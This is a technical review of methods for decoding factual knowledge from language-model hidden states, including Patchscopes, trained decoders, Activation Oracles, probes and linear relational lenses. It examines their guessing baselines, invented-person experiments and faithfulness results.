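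The comparison for the Patchscope is less one-sided. Rebuilt text did better on currencies, foods and products, but the Patchscope was well ahead on constellations and on both tasks about athletes. Its vectors may hold something about an athlete that is missing from the rebuilt text. However, the Patchscope had 32 target layers to try and only a few sports to choose from, so some of its successes will be due to chance.

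Without those extra attempts, it loses almost all of its lead. With layer 15 as the only source layer and the first layer as the only target, its accuracy on currencies fell from 31% to 11%, and its average from 38% to 10%. (Another table in the same paper lists 9% for currencies in what appears to be the same setup.) On Ministral, the average fell from 27% to 9%. Restricting the trained decoder to layer 15 barely lowered its average, which was 61%.

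Correcting for any-layer scoring explains only part of this fall, because Li and colleagues also held the source layer constant. They took both the source and target layers from the setup that works best for a trained decoder. A model without that training hasn't learned to read a layer-15 vector at its first layer, so this pairing may suit a Patchscope poorly. Using the same layer as source and target, which the method's designers suggest as a starting point, might have given a score between 10% and 38%.

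Inversion shows that the hidden states contain enough of the text to answer from, but not that a decoder reconstructs the text first. A trained decoder could in principle read "euro" directly from the vector for "Italy" and get the same score on these tasks.

### How a decoder can supply the fact itself

These results strengthen the main objection to Patchscopes as a test for stored facts. A decoder that has learned Japan's currency can answer "yen" from a vector that only identifies the country. If the target and the decoder are copies of one model, the answer will also match what the target has learned. We would therefore expect the decoder to succeed whether or not the vector stores the currency.

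A rough calculation shows how little the scores can rule out. Let $k$ be the model's accuracy from the text, and $q$ the share of vectors from which the decoder recognises the subject. If the vectors store no currencies and the decoder never guesses right without recognising the country, its accuracy will be about

$$A = qk.$$

For currencies on Llama, $k = 0.82$. The Patchscope would therefore score 31% if it recognised the country in 38% of cases, and the trained decoder would score 79% if it recognised the country in 96%. Some recognition rate $q$ between 0 and 1 can explain any score up to $k$, so no such score is evidence that the vector contains the fact. Only a score above $k$, the text-only baseline, would need another explanation.

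The trained decoder scores higher in a few cases, such as 84% against 76% on sports with Llama. One possible explanation is that chat models tend to give long answers and may not get to the point within 20 tokens, whereas a decoder trained on the LatentQA data learns to answer briefly. This may not be the whole story, because a text-only model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same questions scored only 39% on sports when given the rebuilt texts. The eight-point gap could be a sign of stored information, but it is too small and too inconsistent across models to provide much evidence.

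If recognition is what matters, a vector that yields a country's currency should usually yield other well-known facts about that country. Trying several questions with the same country vectors would test this fairly directly.

Knowledge alone is not enough to decode another model's hidden states. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to decode Llama's, it averaged only 8% on the six tasks, although it gets 68% from the text. Apparently it could not identify the subject of the text from Llama's vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate.

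Questions about the details of a particular text give a decoder less opportunity to use its own knowledge. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at the last token of texts of up to 64 tokens and asked about the texts' general meaning and details, such as who hosted an awards ceremony. With Llama 3.1, the Patchscope produced an answer 99% of the time but scored only 2.7%, even at its best layer, while a decoder trained by the LatentQA method scored 47.5%. With Mistral-Small-24B, the Patchscope scored 1.7% and the trained decoder 51.6%. These figures aren't comparable with the attribute scores, because one vector for a whole passage is harder to read than one for a country's name. Still, one would expect this pattern if a Patchscope's successes depend largely on recognising a familiar subject.

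Zhao and colleagues propose to separate the two sources of an answer. Their first model turns the hidden state into text without seeing the question, and a second model answers from that text alone. They trained the first model further on pairs of its own reconstructions, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. After four rounds, the two-step method scored 60.8% on Llama's hidden states, compared with 49.2% for the best method that answers directly. If the intermediate text mentions Japan but not the yen, and the second model answers "yen", the currency came from the second model. A detail missing from the text may still be in the hidden state, because the first model may have failed to read it.

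### What the original claim covers

Ghandeharioun and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They claim only that a Patchscope shows whether information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". This claim does not depend on whether the yen was in the vector or the later layers retrieved it. The claim is correct, and neither the text-only baseline nor the inversion test contradicts it.

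But decodability in this sense is not very informative about any particular relation. Once a vector identifies Japan, the country's currency, capital and largest city are all decodable, along with any other fact about it that the decoder has learned. We therefore learn little more about the vector from a success on currencies than we would from a success on capitals.

The reply also weakens the comparison with probes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduce the attribute experiment by describing probes as the most common way to check whether hidden states encode an attribute, and they offer the Patchscope as a training-free replacement. But a probe's only information about countries comes from its training examples. If the Patchscope's score measures what later layers can compute, the two percentages measure different things, and the higher one doesn't show that its method is better at checking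 what hidden states encode.

The phrase "post-patching computation" is also misleading, because it can be read as the layers that the model would have run next anyway. If a vector could yield the yen through those layers, the model could use that fact later in the same run. But many of the patches move a vector to an earlier layer. A vector from layer 15 inserted at the first layer passes through layers 2 to 15 a second time, which never happens in normal operation. Those layers include the ones where MLPs add facts about a subject, so the second pass can retrieve a currency that the first one did not.

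A narrower score would count only target layers at or after the source layer. It would test whether the remaining layers can produce the fact, though it would still not show that the vector stores it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran every pair of layers on GPT-J, so they could calculate this score without new experiments. The restriction would probably lower scores most for middle and late source layers, because those have the fewest layers left.

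### Answers that the text does not contain

The text-only baseline exposes a weakness of the six tasks that other tasks may not share. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues gave a model a hidden instruction to pretend to be a famous scientist. The trained decoder saw only the hidden states of the user's messages and had to help identify the scientist. It beat GPT-4, which read both sides of the conversation, by 18.7 percentage points, so the visible text was not enough for this task. But the scientist's name was in the target model's input, and attention could have copied it into the later hidden states. The decoder may still have been recovering text from a part of the input that GPT-4 did not see.

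A stricter test puts the information in the model's weights but not in its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. A decoder trained with hidden states from only the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

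*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared three such models using a decoder trained to describe a hidden state well enough for another model to rebuild it from the description. At positions where the three models had processed exactly the same words, the decoder named each model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time. Reconstructing the text can't explain this, because the same text gave a different answer for each model. These results are for trained decoders, though, and don't show that an untrained Patchscope could do the same.

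Neither repeat of the six tasks included a probe trained on the newer models, so GPT-J remains the only model in these studies where both a probe and a Patchscope were tested on those relations. Li and colleagues ran both on the same copy of Llama 3.1, but on facts about invented people.

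## Experiments with invented people

When a decoder answers "yen" from a vector for Japan, the answer may come from the vector or from the decoder's own weights. Researchers can rule out the decoder's weights by planting facts in the target model. They invent a person, fine-tune the target model on texts about that person, and use a decoder that never saw those texts. If the decoder then names the person's favourite food, either the hidden state supplied the answer or the decoder guessed. In the rough formula $A = qk$ for the score of a decoder that only recognises the subject, $k$ is the decoder's own knowledge. Planting facts sets $k$ to zero, so accuracy above the rate of lucky guesses is evidence that the answers came from the vector.

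This works only if the decoder is a separate model. GPT-J decoded its own vectors in the original comparison, so it could retrieve a currency after the patch. A target model that decodes its own vectors could retrieve a planted fact in the same way.

Under the formal definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a reader of hidden states can outperform a reader of only the text when the hidden states contain something that the text does not. Secrets that a model learned in fine-tuning are the case that meets this condition.

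### PersonaQA

The PersonaQA dataset describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts in total. Li and colleagues, who built the dataset, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral on these texts. The dataset has three versions, which differ in how much a decoder could guess.

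| Version | Example | Country | Sport | Music | Basis for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | Mohammad Aziz | Pakistan | cricket | classical | the name |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz | France | skiing | alternative rock | how common each answer is |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna | Veloria | Zephyrball | Melodic Fusion | none |

To collect hidden states, Li and colleagues had the target model read "My name is" followed by the person's name, a sentence they had kept out of the fine-tuning texts. The Patchscope then continued prompts such as "The favorite food of x". They also used the decoder trained on the LatentQA data, which contains nothing about these people.

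The target model had learned most of the fantasy facts. Given the start of a sentence about a person, the fine-tuned Llama completed between 50% (board games) and 92% (music genres) of them correctly, while the original Llama got none. Averaged over the six attributes, the readouts scored as follows on Llama:

| Version | Text only (%) | Patchscope (%) | Trained decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 15 | 23 | 33 |
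| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readouts scored zero on all six fantasy attributes. The results for Ministral were the same, except for one Patchscope hit where the answer happened to be part of a longer word.

The trained decoder named 72% of countries correctly when they fitted the names, but only 3% in the shuffled version, where they didn't. On Ministral, its accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. Li and colleagues also took the decoder's answers for the target model that had learned the shuffled facts and scored them against the original stereotypes, and 94% of the countries matched. The target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, for example, but a decoder with these scores will usually answer "Pakistan". The decoder's earlier successes apparently came from recovering the name from the hidden states and guessing the rest.

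The zeros on fantasy facts are harder to interpret, because the vectors might contain these facts even though neither readout can report them. To output "Zephyrball", the decoder has to produce a novel sequence of several tokens, and a vector could distinguish this sport from the others without encoding its spelling. The shuffled version avoids this problem because every decoder can already produce the words "France" and "skiing". The trained decoder's failure on the shuffled version, where it scored 4%, is therefore more informative than the zeros on fantasy facts.

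### Lucky hits when there are few possible answers

On the shuffled facts, the Patchscope scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games, significantly better than the text-only baseline. This looks like a partial success, but the Patchscope counts as right if any of 32 target layers produces the answer. If the vectors contain nothing useful, the chance of a hit is

$$P(\text{hit}) = \sum_{o\in D} p_o,$$

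where $D$ is the set of different answers that appear somewhere in the 32 continuations, and $p_o$ is the share of people whose answer is $o$. A model that mentions football, tennis and cricket in the course of 32 attempts has covered a fair share of the sports people play. There are many more dishes than sports, which would explain why the Patchscope scored 0% on foods and 1% on drinks.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by asking an ordinary Llama the same questions 32 times with different random seeds and no hidden states, again counting any success.

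| Shuffled facts, any of 32 attempts | Country (%) | Food (%) | Drink (%) | Music (%) | Sport (%) | Board game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscope | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| No hidden states | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 19 |

The Patchscope can get most of its score on sports and games without any hidden state. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the chat model's long answers. That is plausible, but they would need to rerun the test with a model that answers briefly to confirm it.

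### The one direct comparison with a probe

The original fantasy set was too small to train a probe, so Li and colleagues made a larger one with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The comparison went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the target model, again Llama, on texts about all 200 people.
2. Fine-tune the decoder model on texts about 160 of them. For the trained decoder, continue with the LatentQA data.
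3. Train one logistic regression per attribute on the target model's hidden states for 160 people, taken from layer 15 at the last token of "My name is" plus the name.
4. Test all three methods on the remaining 40 people.

The second step gives the decoder the vocabulary it lacked, including the fact that Zephyrball is a sport. The decoder has never been given information about which of the 40 test people play it.

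As a control, Li and colleagues then kept this decoder but replaced the target model with an ordinary Llama. That model had not been trained on text about any of the invented people, so its hidden states could not contain facts about them. The last two columns give the results for this control.

| Attribute | Target model's own recall (%) | Probe (%) | Patchscope (%) | Trained decoder (%) | Patchscope, ignorant target (%) | Trained decoder, ignorant target (%) |
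|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Food | 91 | 38 | 35 | 25 | 38 | 45 |
| Drink | 78 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 28 |
| Music | 79 | 20 | 47 | 23 | 42 | 23 |
| Sport | 97 | 25 | 34 | 15 | 35 | 26 |
| Board game | 79 | 20 | 43 | 28 | 50 | 28 |
| Average | 74 | 25 | 35 | 24 | 37 | 27 |

There is no sign that facts stored in the target model contribute to the Patchscope's 35% score, which is ten points above the probe's. The Patchscope scores slightly higher overall when the target model lacks those facts, and it scores higher on five of the six attributes.

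Guessing could easily produce a score of this size. Suppose an attribute has ten equally common answers. The decoder has learned all ten from its 160 people, so its guesses will tend to be among them. If its 32 continuations mention three or four different answers on average, it will score about 35%. The probe gives only one answer, so the Patchscope's extra attempts are enough to explain its higher score.

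Li and colleagues take the rise from zero to 24–35% as a sign that a decoder must share the target model's knowledge. But shared facts can't explain the rise, because the decoder gained a list of possible answers without ever seeing the facts about the 40 test people.

The probe's score may not be much better. The trained decoder also gives one answer per person and source layer, and it averaged 27% with the ignorant target. With ten equally common answers, we would expect 10%. I can think of two explanations, with very different implications for the probe.

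One possible explanation is that the control used people whose biographies the decoder was trained on. Li and colleagues describe the names in the control as known to the decoder. In that case, some of the 27% comes from recognising a name in the vector and recalling facts about that person, and the probe's 25% could still be well above chance. The Patchscope's 37% would also overstate how often it guesses correctly by luck, so some of its 35% could come from facts it reads from the vector.

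The other possibility is that the control used the same 40 test people. Neither model would then know anything about them, so the decoder would have got its 27% by favouring common answers, and the answers would have to be quite unevenly distributed. The probe's 25% would be no better than that. The scores for individual attributes give this some support. The probe and the trained decoder with the ignorant target both do best on foods and worst on countries, and their scores have a correlation of about 0.88, although that is from only six attributes. Two methods that mostly give the most common answer would produce this pattern. Knowing the share of people with the most common food, sport and so on would settle the question.

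### What the probe's low score can mean

The probe is trained only on 160 vectors and their labels. The researchers assigned the fantasy attributes arbitrarily, so one person's name carries no information about another's sport. Without using the vectors, a probe can learn only which answers are common. If its accuracy on people outside the training set is higher than always guessing the most common answer would give, the target model must have given the vectors of people with the same attribute something in common. Training the same probe on vectors from an ordinary Llama would check this, since its accuracy should then fall to that baseline.

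The target model could state 97% of the sports, so a score as low as 25% doesn't show that it lacks the facts. It may store them weakly at the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Models given a single biography per person memorised the texts, but even after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they struggled to answer questions about the rest. Nearly linear probes showed that the facts were spread over the other words of the biography. Models given several wordings of each biography, or versions with the sentences shuffled, encoded the facts almost linearly at the name and could answer the questions. A model that always sees the same text can presumably predict a birthplace from the words just before it, so training does little to link the birthplace to the name.

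PersonaQA has many different texts per person, which should favour storing facts at the name, but the target model's knowledge was still patchy. It gave the correct country only 20% of the time, so the probe's 18% on that attribute is little evidence of how well probes work.

The probe also had only about 16 people per answer to fit its $10 \times 4{,}097 = 40{,}970$ weights. Li and colleagues penalised large weights and stopped the training algorithm after five iterations, compared with a default limit of 100 in their software. This combination can leave a classifier that almost always gives the most common answer. For comparison, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) used 8,000 prompts to probe Llama 2 7B for the birth years of real people, and chose layer 8 after trying a range of layers. Its setting was also more favourable, because earlier work had already found that birth years are linearly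 decodable.

Finally, the probe may have read the wrong token or layer. It read one token at layer 15, a layer Li and colleagues chose to match the trained decoder. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism in which a subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that the question asks for. They prove that $6R\log N + 1$ dimensions are enough for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations in a one-layer transformer. For 200 people and six attributes, that is fewer than 300 dimensions, so a vector of 4,096 numbers should have ample room. They add that for names of several tokens, this structure might emerge only at intermediate layers. An invented name like "Thexyx Wyryx" takes several tokens, and nobody knows in advance at which layer a model will have combined them and added the attributes. A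 sweep over layers and tokens, using one set of people to choose the best combination and another to test it, would show how much the probe missed by reading only one token at one layer.

### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tried to train a decoder that can read planted facts without having seen any. Their Activation Oracles extend the LatentQA approach to about a million training examples:

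| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions (the LatentQA data) | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after this? |

The third task can use any text without labels, because the tokens to predict come from the text itself. They never overlap with the tokens whose hidden states the decoder receives, so the decoder can't succeed just by identifying those tokens.

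The decoder's prompt contains the source layer's number, one question mark as a placeholder for each saved vector, and the question. After the second layer, the method adds each saved vector $v_i$ to the placeholder's own vector $h_i$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Replacing the placeholder's vector, as a Patchscope does, caused problems in training. The vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold by the injection layer. The training vectors all came from the original models, not from fine-tuned copies, so the decoder must generalise to read a planted fact.

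The original PersonaQA data was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues made their own shuffled version with advice from Li and colleagues. It has 500 texts about each of 100 people. They chose shuffled facts over fantasy facts so that the answers would be words already in the decoder's vocabulary. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B on these texts, ran each model on "My name is" followed by a name, and gave the decoder the hidden states from the whole sentence.

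On these open models, an untrained decoder, which amounts to a Patchscope with a single fixed target layer, was about 5% accurate, and a decoder trained on the full mixture was about 14% accurate. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, and the choice of training mixture made no clear difference. Unlike the decoders for the open models, the Haiku decoder replaced the placeholder's vector, used full fine-tuning instead of a small set of added weights, and read only the last three tokens. The higher score may therefore reflect the method, the way Haiku learned the facts, or both.

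This experiment had no probe because many answers belonged to only three to five people. Karvonen and colleagues cite the 25% score of Li and colleagues' probe as a sign that the task is hard, but the two scores have different baselines. If each answer belongs to three to five of the 100 people, a random choice from the list is right 3 to 5% of the time, compared with 10% for ten equally common answers. The 14% score is then roughly three to five times the guessing rate, and the probe's 25% is two and a half times, though both figures would change if some answers were more common than others.

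The fine-tuned models' accuracy on the planted facts also depended on the question format. They correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the decoders did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the decoders may access information that those models often fail to use. A decoder trained on 336,000 yes-or-no questions may also just be better at that format.

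Karvonen and colleagues got better results from reading the hidden states of the whole sentence than from reading only the last token of the name. This fits the idea that a probe on that one token misses some information, although more tokens also make it easier for a decoder to infer the name.

### Follow-ups in 2026

A forum post, *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, reports a small independent rerun on Qwen3-8B. Its decoder has about 295,000 trained parameters, while the original has about 175 million. It answered 6.8% of the open questions correctly, or 11.5% when the hidden states were collected differently, and did worse than the original decoder. The more important finding is that the original decoder scored 60% on the yes-or-no version without any hidden states. The published score with hidden states was 69%, so around half of its margin over chance may not depend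 on them. The post also reports a suspected bug in the original code that makes the "no" questions vary between runs, so the comparison is only approximate.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a similar problem outside PersonaQA. It tested Activation Oracles on politically sensitive facts that Chinese models conceal. The answers were comparable or better without any hidden states, because the decoder was a fine-tuned Qwen and already had the facts in its weights. As with the target that lacked the facts, the decoder's score did not measure what the target model's vectors contained.

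Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, included PersonaQA among eleven tests for such decoders. With better training conversations, hidden states from five neighbouring layers and stronger injection, the overall chance-adjusted score rose from 0.24 to 0.44. However, they describe the PersonaQA task as asking about the system prompt in use, whereas the original gave the target model only a name, so their PersonaQA results may not be comparable with the 14%.

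Other follow-up work addresses how to choose one answer when a decoder produces several. On a task with planted secret words, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but the filter discarded about four fifths of the items. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate a decoder's confidence on secret words. They recommend scoring each candidate directly when the possible answers are known, and otherwise using the agreement among 20 sampled answers. For the attributes with ten possible answers, scoring the candidates would produce one answer per person from the decoder, as the probe does. It would not remove the influence of stereotypes, because a decoder that infers Pakistan from the name Mohammad Aziz can be confident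 and consistent.

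## Why some relations are easier to read linearly

A linear probe can fail because it lacks labels or because of how the model represents the fact. Linear maps that don't need a class for each answer help to distinguish these causes. In the GPT-J comparison, the linear probe scored zero on countries' capitals and 5% on companies' chief executives. A linear map computed from GPT-J's own derivatives finds the right capital for 88% of countries, so that relation can be read linearly even though the probe failed. The same method finds only 6% of chief executives.

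### A linear map from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues call their maps linear relational embeddings. For capitals, let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of a country's name at some intermediate layer, and let $o$ be the last-layer hidden state from which GPT-J predicts the answer. The layers in between compute a function $o = F(s)$. It is nonlinear, but close to any example $s_i$ a linear function approximates it:

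$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i), \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i}.$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ is a matrix of derivatives, which give the effect of a small change in each number of $s$ on each number of $o$. Averaging over $n = 8$ example countries gives one map for the whole relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

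To read the fact for a new country, one applies this map to the country's vector and decodes the result with the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The factor $\beta$ corrects for the averaged derivatives, which underestimate how much $o$ changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues measured this on four relations, found that the estimates were too small by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3, and suspect that layer normalisation is the cause. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2.25, the value they chose, increased the maps' average agreement with GPT-J from 43% to 59%.

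The method has features of both probes and training-free readouts. Like a probe, it uses labelled facts. It computes a derivative for each of eight facts, with the other seven and their answers in the prompt as worked examples. Hernandez and colleagues also searched over labelled facts to choose a layer for each relation. But the method doesn't train a classifier. It scores every token in the vocabulary, so its accuracy isn't capped, as a probe's is, by answers missing from the training data.

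The map is also less able than a Patchscope to supply the answer itself. After a patch, the later layers can look up the capital of whichever country they receive. $W$ is the same for all countries and is computed from derivatives at eight countries other than Japan, where any parts of the MLP layers that respond specifically to Japan were presumably inactive. $W$ could still contain some knowledge from the later layers, because the derivatives depend on those layers' weights.

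### How often the maps agree with the model

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same top token:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_t\,\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LRE}(s_i)\big)_t = \arg\max_t\,\big(W_U F(s_i)\big)_t\Big].$$

Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J states correctly, so a faithful answer in their test is also correct, at least in its first token. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, but counted agreement with the model's answer whether or not that answer was correct.

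| Relation | Different answers | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness, GPT-J (%) | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country largest city | 24 | 1.0 | 92 | 92 |
| Country capital city | 24 | 1.0 | 88 | 88 |
| Plays professional sport | 5 | 63.6 | 76 | 95 |
| Person's university | 69 | 1.3 | 64 | 59 |
| Country currency | 23 | 1.3 | 58 | 40 |
| Landmark on continent | 5 | 189.4 | 56 | 92 |
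| Plays position in sport | 14 | 68.0 | 42 | 61 |
| Star constellation | 31 | 11.7 | 41 | 47 |
| Product by company | 30 | 17.4 | 31 | 68 |
| Person's father | 968 | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Company CEO | 287 | 1.0 | 6 | 5 |

Across all 47 relations, GPT-J's scores range from 6% for chief executives to 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives, and about half are above 60%. The OLMo scores are somewhat inflated because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored. Their 87.5% for capitals also comes from fewer than ten test countries, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change it by over ten points, while the 7.5% for fathers comes from hundreds of people.

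Relations whose answers are names of people or companies are the hardest to read linearly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model may have too many such names to encode linearly at a single layer. But a linear map can, in principle, handle a large number of answers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, where every subject had its own answer in each of up to 16 relations. Once the vectors had enough dimensions (128 was enough for perfect recall), a linear map recovered the answers for held-out subjects almost perfectly.

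Low faithfulness also doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear, because the averaged derivatives can miss linear structure. For example, on GPT-J the trained probe scored 59% on products and 76% on playing positions, while the map scored 31% and 42%. The probe has some advantage because it chooses from a short list of answers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* compared the two approaches on four properties of sentences: language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness. The derivative-based map came close to a trained probe only on truthfulness, and its results depended heavily on the choice of $\beta$.

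More data can reveal linear structure too. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map for each relation on hundreds of real people, companies, films, buildings or programming languages, and tested it on others of the same kind. The map predicted the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer's first token. They report that Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding of these output vectors from a few examples. Across five language models, the map's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 is perfect) was 0.69 for people at the best layer, and 0.44 for films, the lowest of the five groups. Ravfogel and colleagues then repeated the test on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models know. The right token ranked first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

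Hernandez and colleagues also ran their maps in reverse. To make GPT-J give another subject's answer $o'$, they added $W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$ to the subject's vector, where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. This worked for 99% of capitals and 98% of currencies. The currency result is surprising because the map's faithfulness was only 58%. It suggests that the map captures directions that GPT-J uses, even when the map doesn't rank the right token first. For chief executives, only 31% of edits worked, though this was five times the faithfulness.

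### Answers that the model does not output

Hernandez and colleagues apply such a map to hidden states throughout a text and call this an attribute lens. It resembles the logit lens, but gives an answer for a chosen relation instead of the next token. They tested it on two kinds of prompt that mislead GPT-J, with 11,891 prompts of each kind. The first kind states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begins the sentence a third time. The second states the falsehood once and adds an instruction to repeat it exactly.

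| Prompt | GPT-J's output is right (%) | Attribute lens is right (%) | Right answer in the lens's top three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated | 2 | 54 | 71 |
| Instruction to repeat | 3 | 63 | 78 |

GPT-J nearly always outputs the falsehood, but decoding the vector at the last mention of "England" still gives London more than half the time. Decoding hidden states can therefore recover a fact that the model's output contradicts.

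However, the lens returns an answer for any subject, even one the model knows nothing about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about invented stars, buildings and companies, where the right response is to decline. The models made up answers more often for relations that a linear map fits well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 over 15 relations. A made-up star, for instance, was assigned to Scorpius. Lu and colleagues suspect that the linear structure leads the model to produce a plausible object when no fact is available, although their evidence is only correlational. If they are right, a sensible answer from an attribute lens is weak evidence that the model has learned that fact.

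### Lenses that do not depend on a relation

The Jacobian lens averages derivatives over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it at layer $\ell$ as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

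Here $t$ is the position of the hidden state, $t'$ is that position or any later one, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The average runs over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining data, so the method needs text but no labels. It produces a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top word at several layers was "orange".

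A researcher can't give this lens a question. At "States", it might list "dollar" or "Congress", and there is no way to steer it towards money. It also covers only single-token words. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they switch to predictions of the next token in the last few.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. This is surprising because the logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so the Jacobian lens ought to do at least as well in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is closer to its intended use. These results are weak grounds for generalising, because GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters, the test fitted the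 Jacobian lens on 30 to 150 sequences instead of 1,000, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens was unreliable in early layers and useless on the models BLOOM and OPT.

### Predicting faithfulness from the subject alone

Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens to ask why faithfulness varies so much. Their entity lens takes derivatives at subjects of one type, such as countries, with the prompt "[subject] is known for":

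$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i).$$

Subtracting the reference subjects $s_i$ is meant to leave what distinguishes a subject from others of its type. For Russia, that was expected to mean words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" rather than "Europe". The lens never receives the relation or any of its answers. The median rank it gave to the answer OLMo produces when a prompt states the relation was about 7 for capitals and about 32,000 for chief executives.

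Across the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, these ranks predicted faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear readability depends largely on what the subject's vector already encodes, and less on the relation. The vector for "France" makes Paris prominent regardless of the prompt, but the vector for a company's name doesn't do the same for its chief executive.

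The correlation varies with the relations, model and prompt used. It was 0.42 at first, because OLMo's tokenizer put a bare space before years, and on two relations about presidents the map and the model both predicted that space every time. The correction was clearly right, but it shows how much two relations out of 28 can affect the result. On GPT-J the correlation was only 0.43. On Qwen3 8B it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt, and the plain logit lens reached 0.79. The logit lens result supports the general idea, since that lens also uses no information about the relation, but it doesn't support the entity lens in particular. Frequency in the training data may also explain why some relations are easier to read linearly. The number of OLMo's training documents that mention a relation's answers correlated with faithfulness at 0.57.

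A second experiment separated the two parts of the map, $\beta W s$ and the constant $b$. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia, and combined the constant for capitals with the matrix for largest cities. This hybrid gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map for capitals, while the constant alone gave none. The matrix therefore seems to have a similar effect in both relations, promoting cities associated with the country, while the constant selects the kind of city. The reverse hybrid was less successful, with 8 largest cities against 12.

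The high score for capitals holds mainly for prominent countries. In the same experiment, OLMo gave all 22 capitals correctly, but its linear map found only 12. The map was right on 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset and on 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which texts mention less often. Its mistakes included Paris for Morocco and Geneva for Switzerland.

### Shared answers, first tokens and confused names

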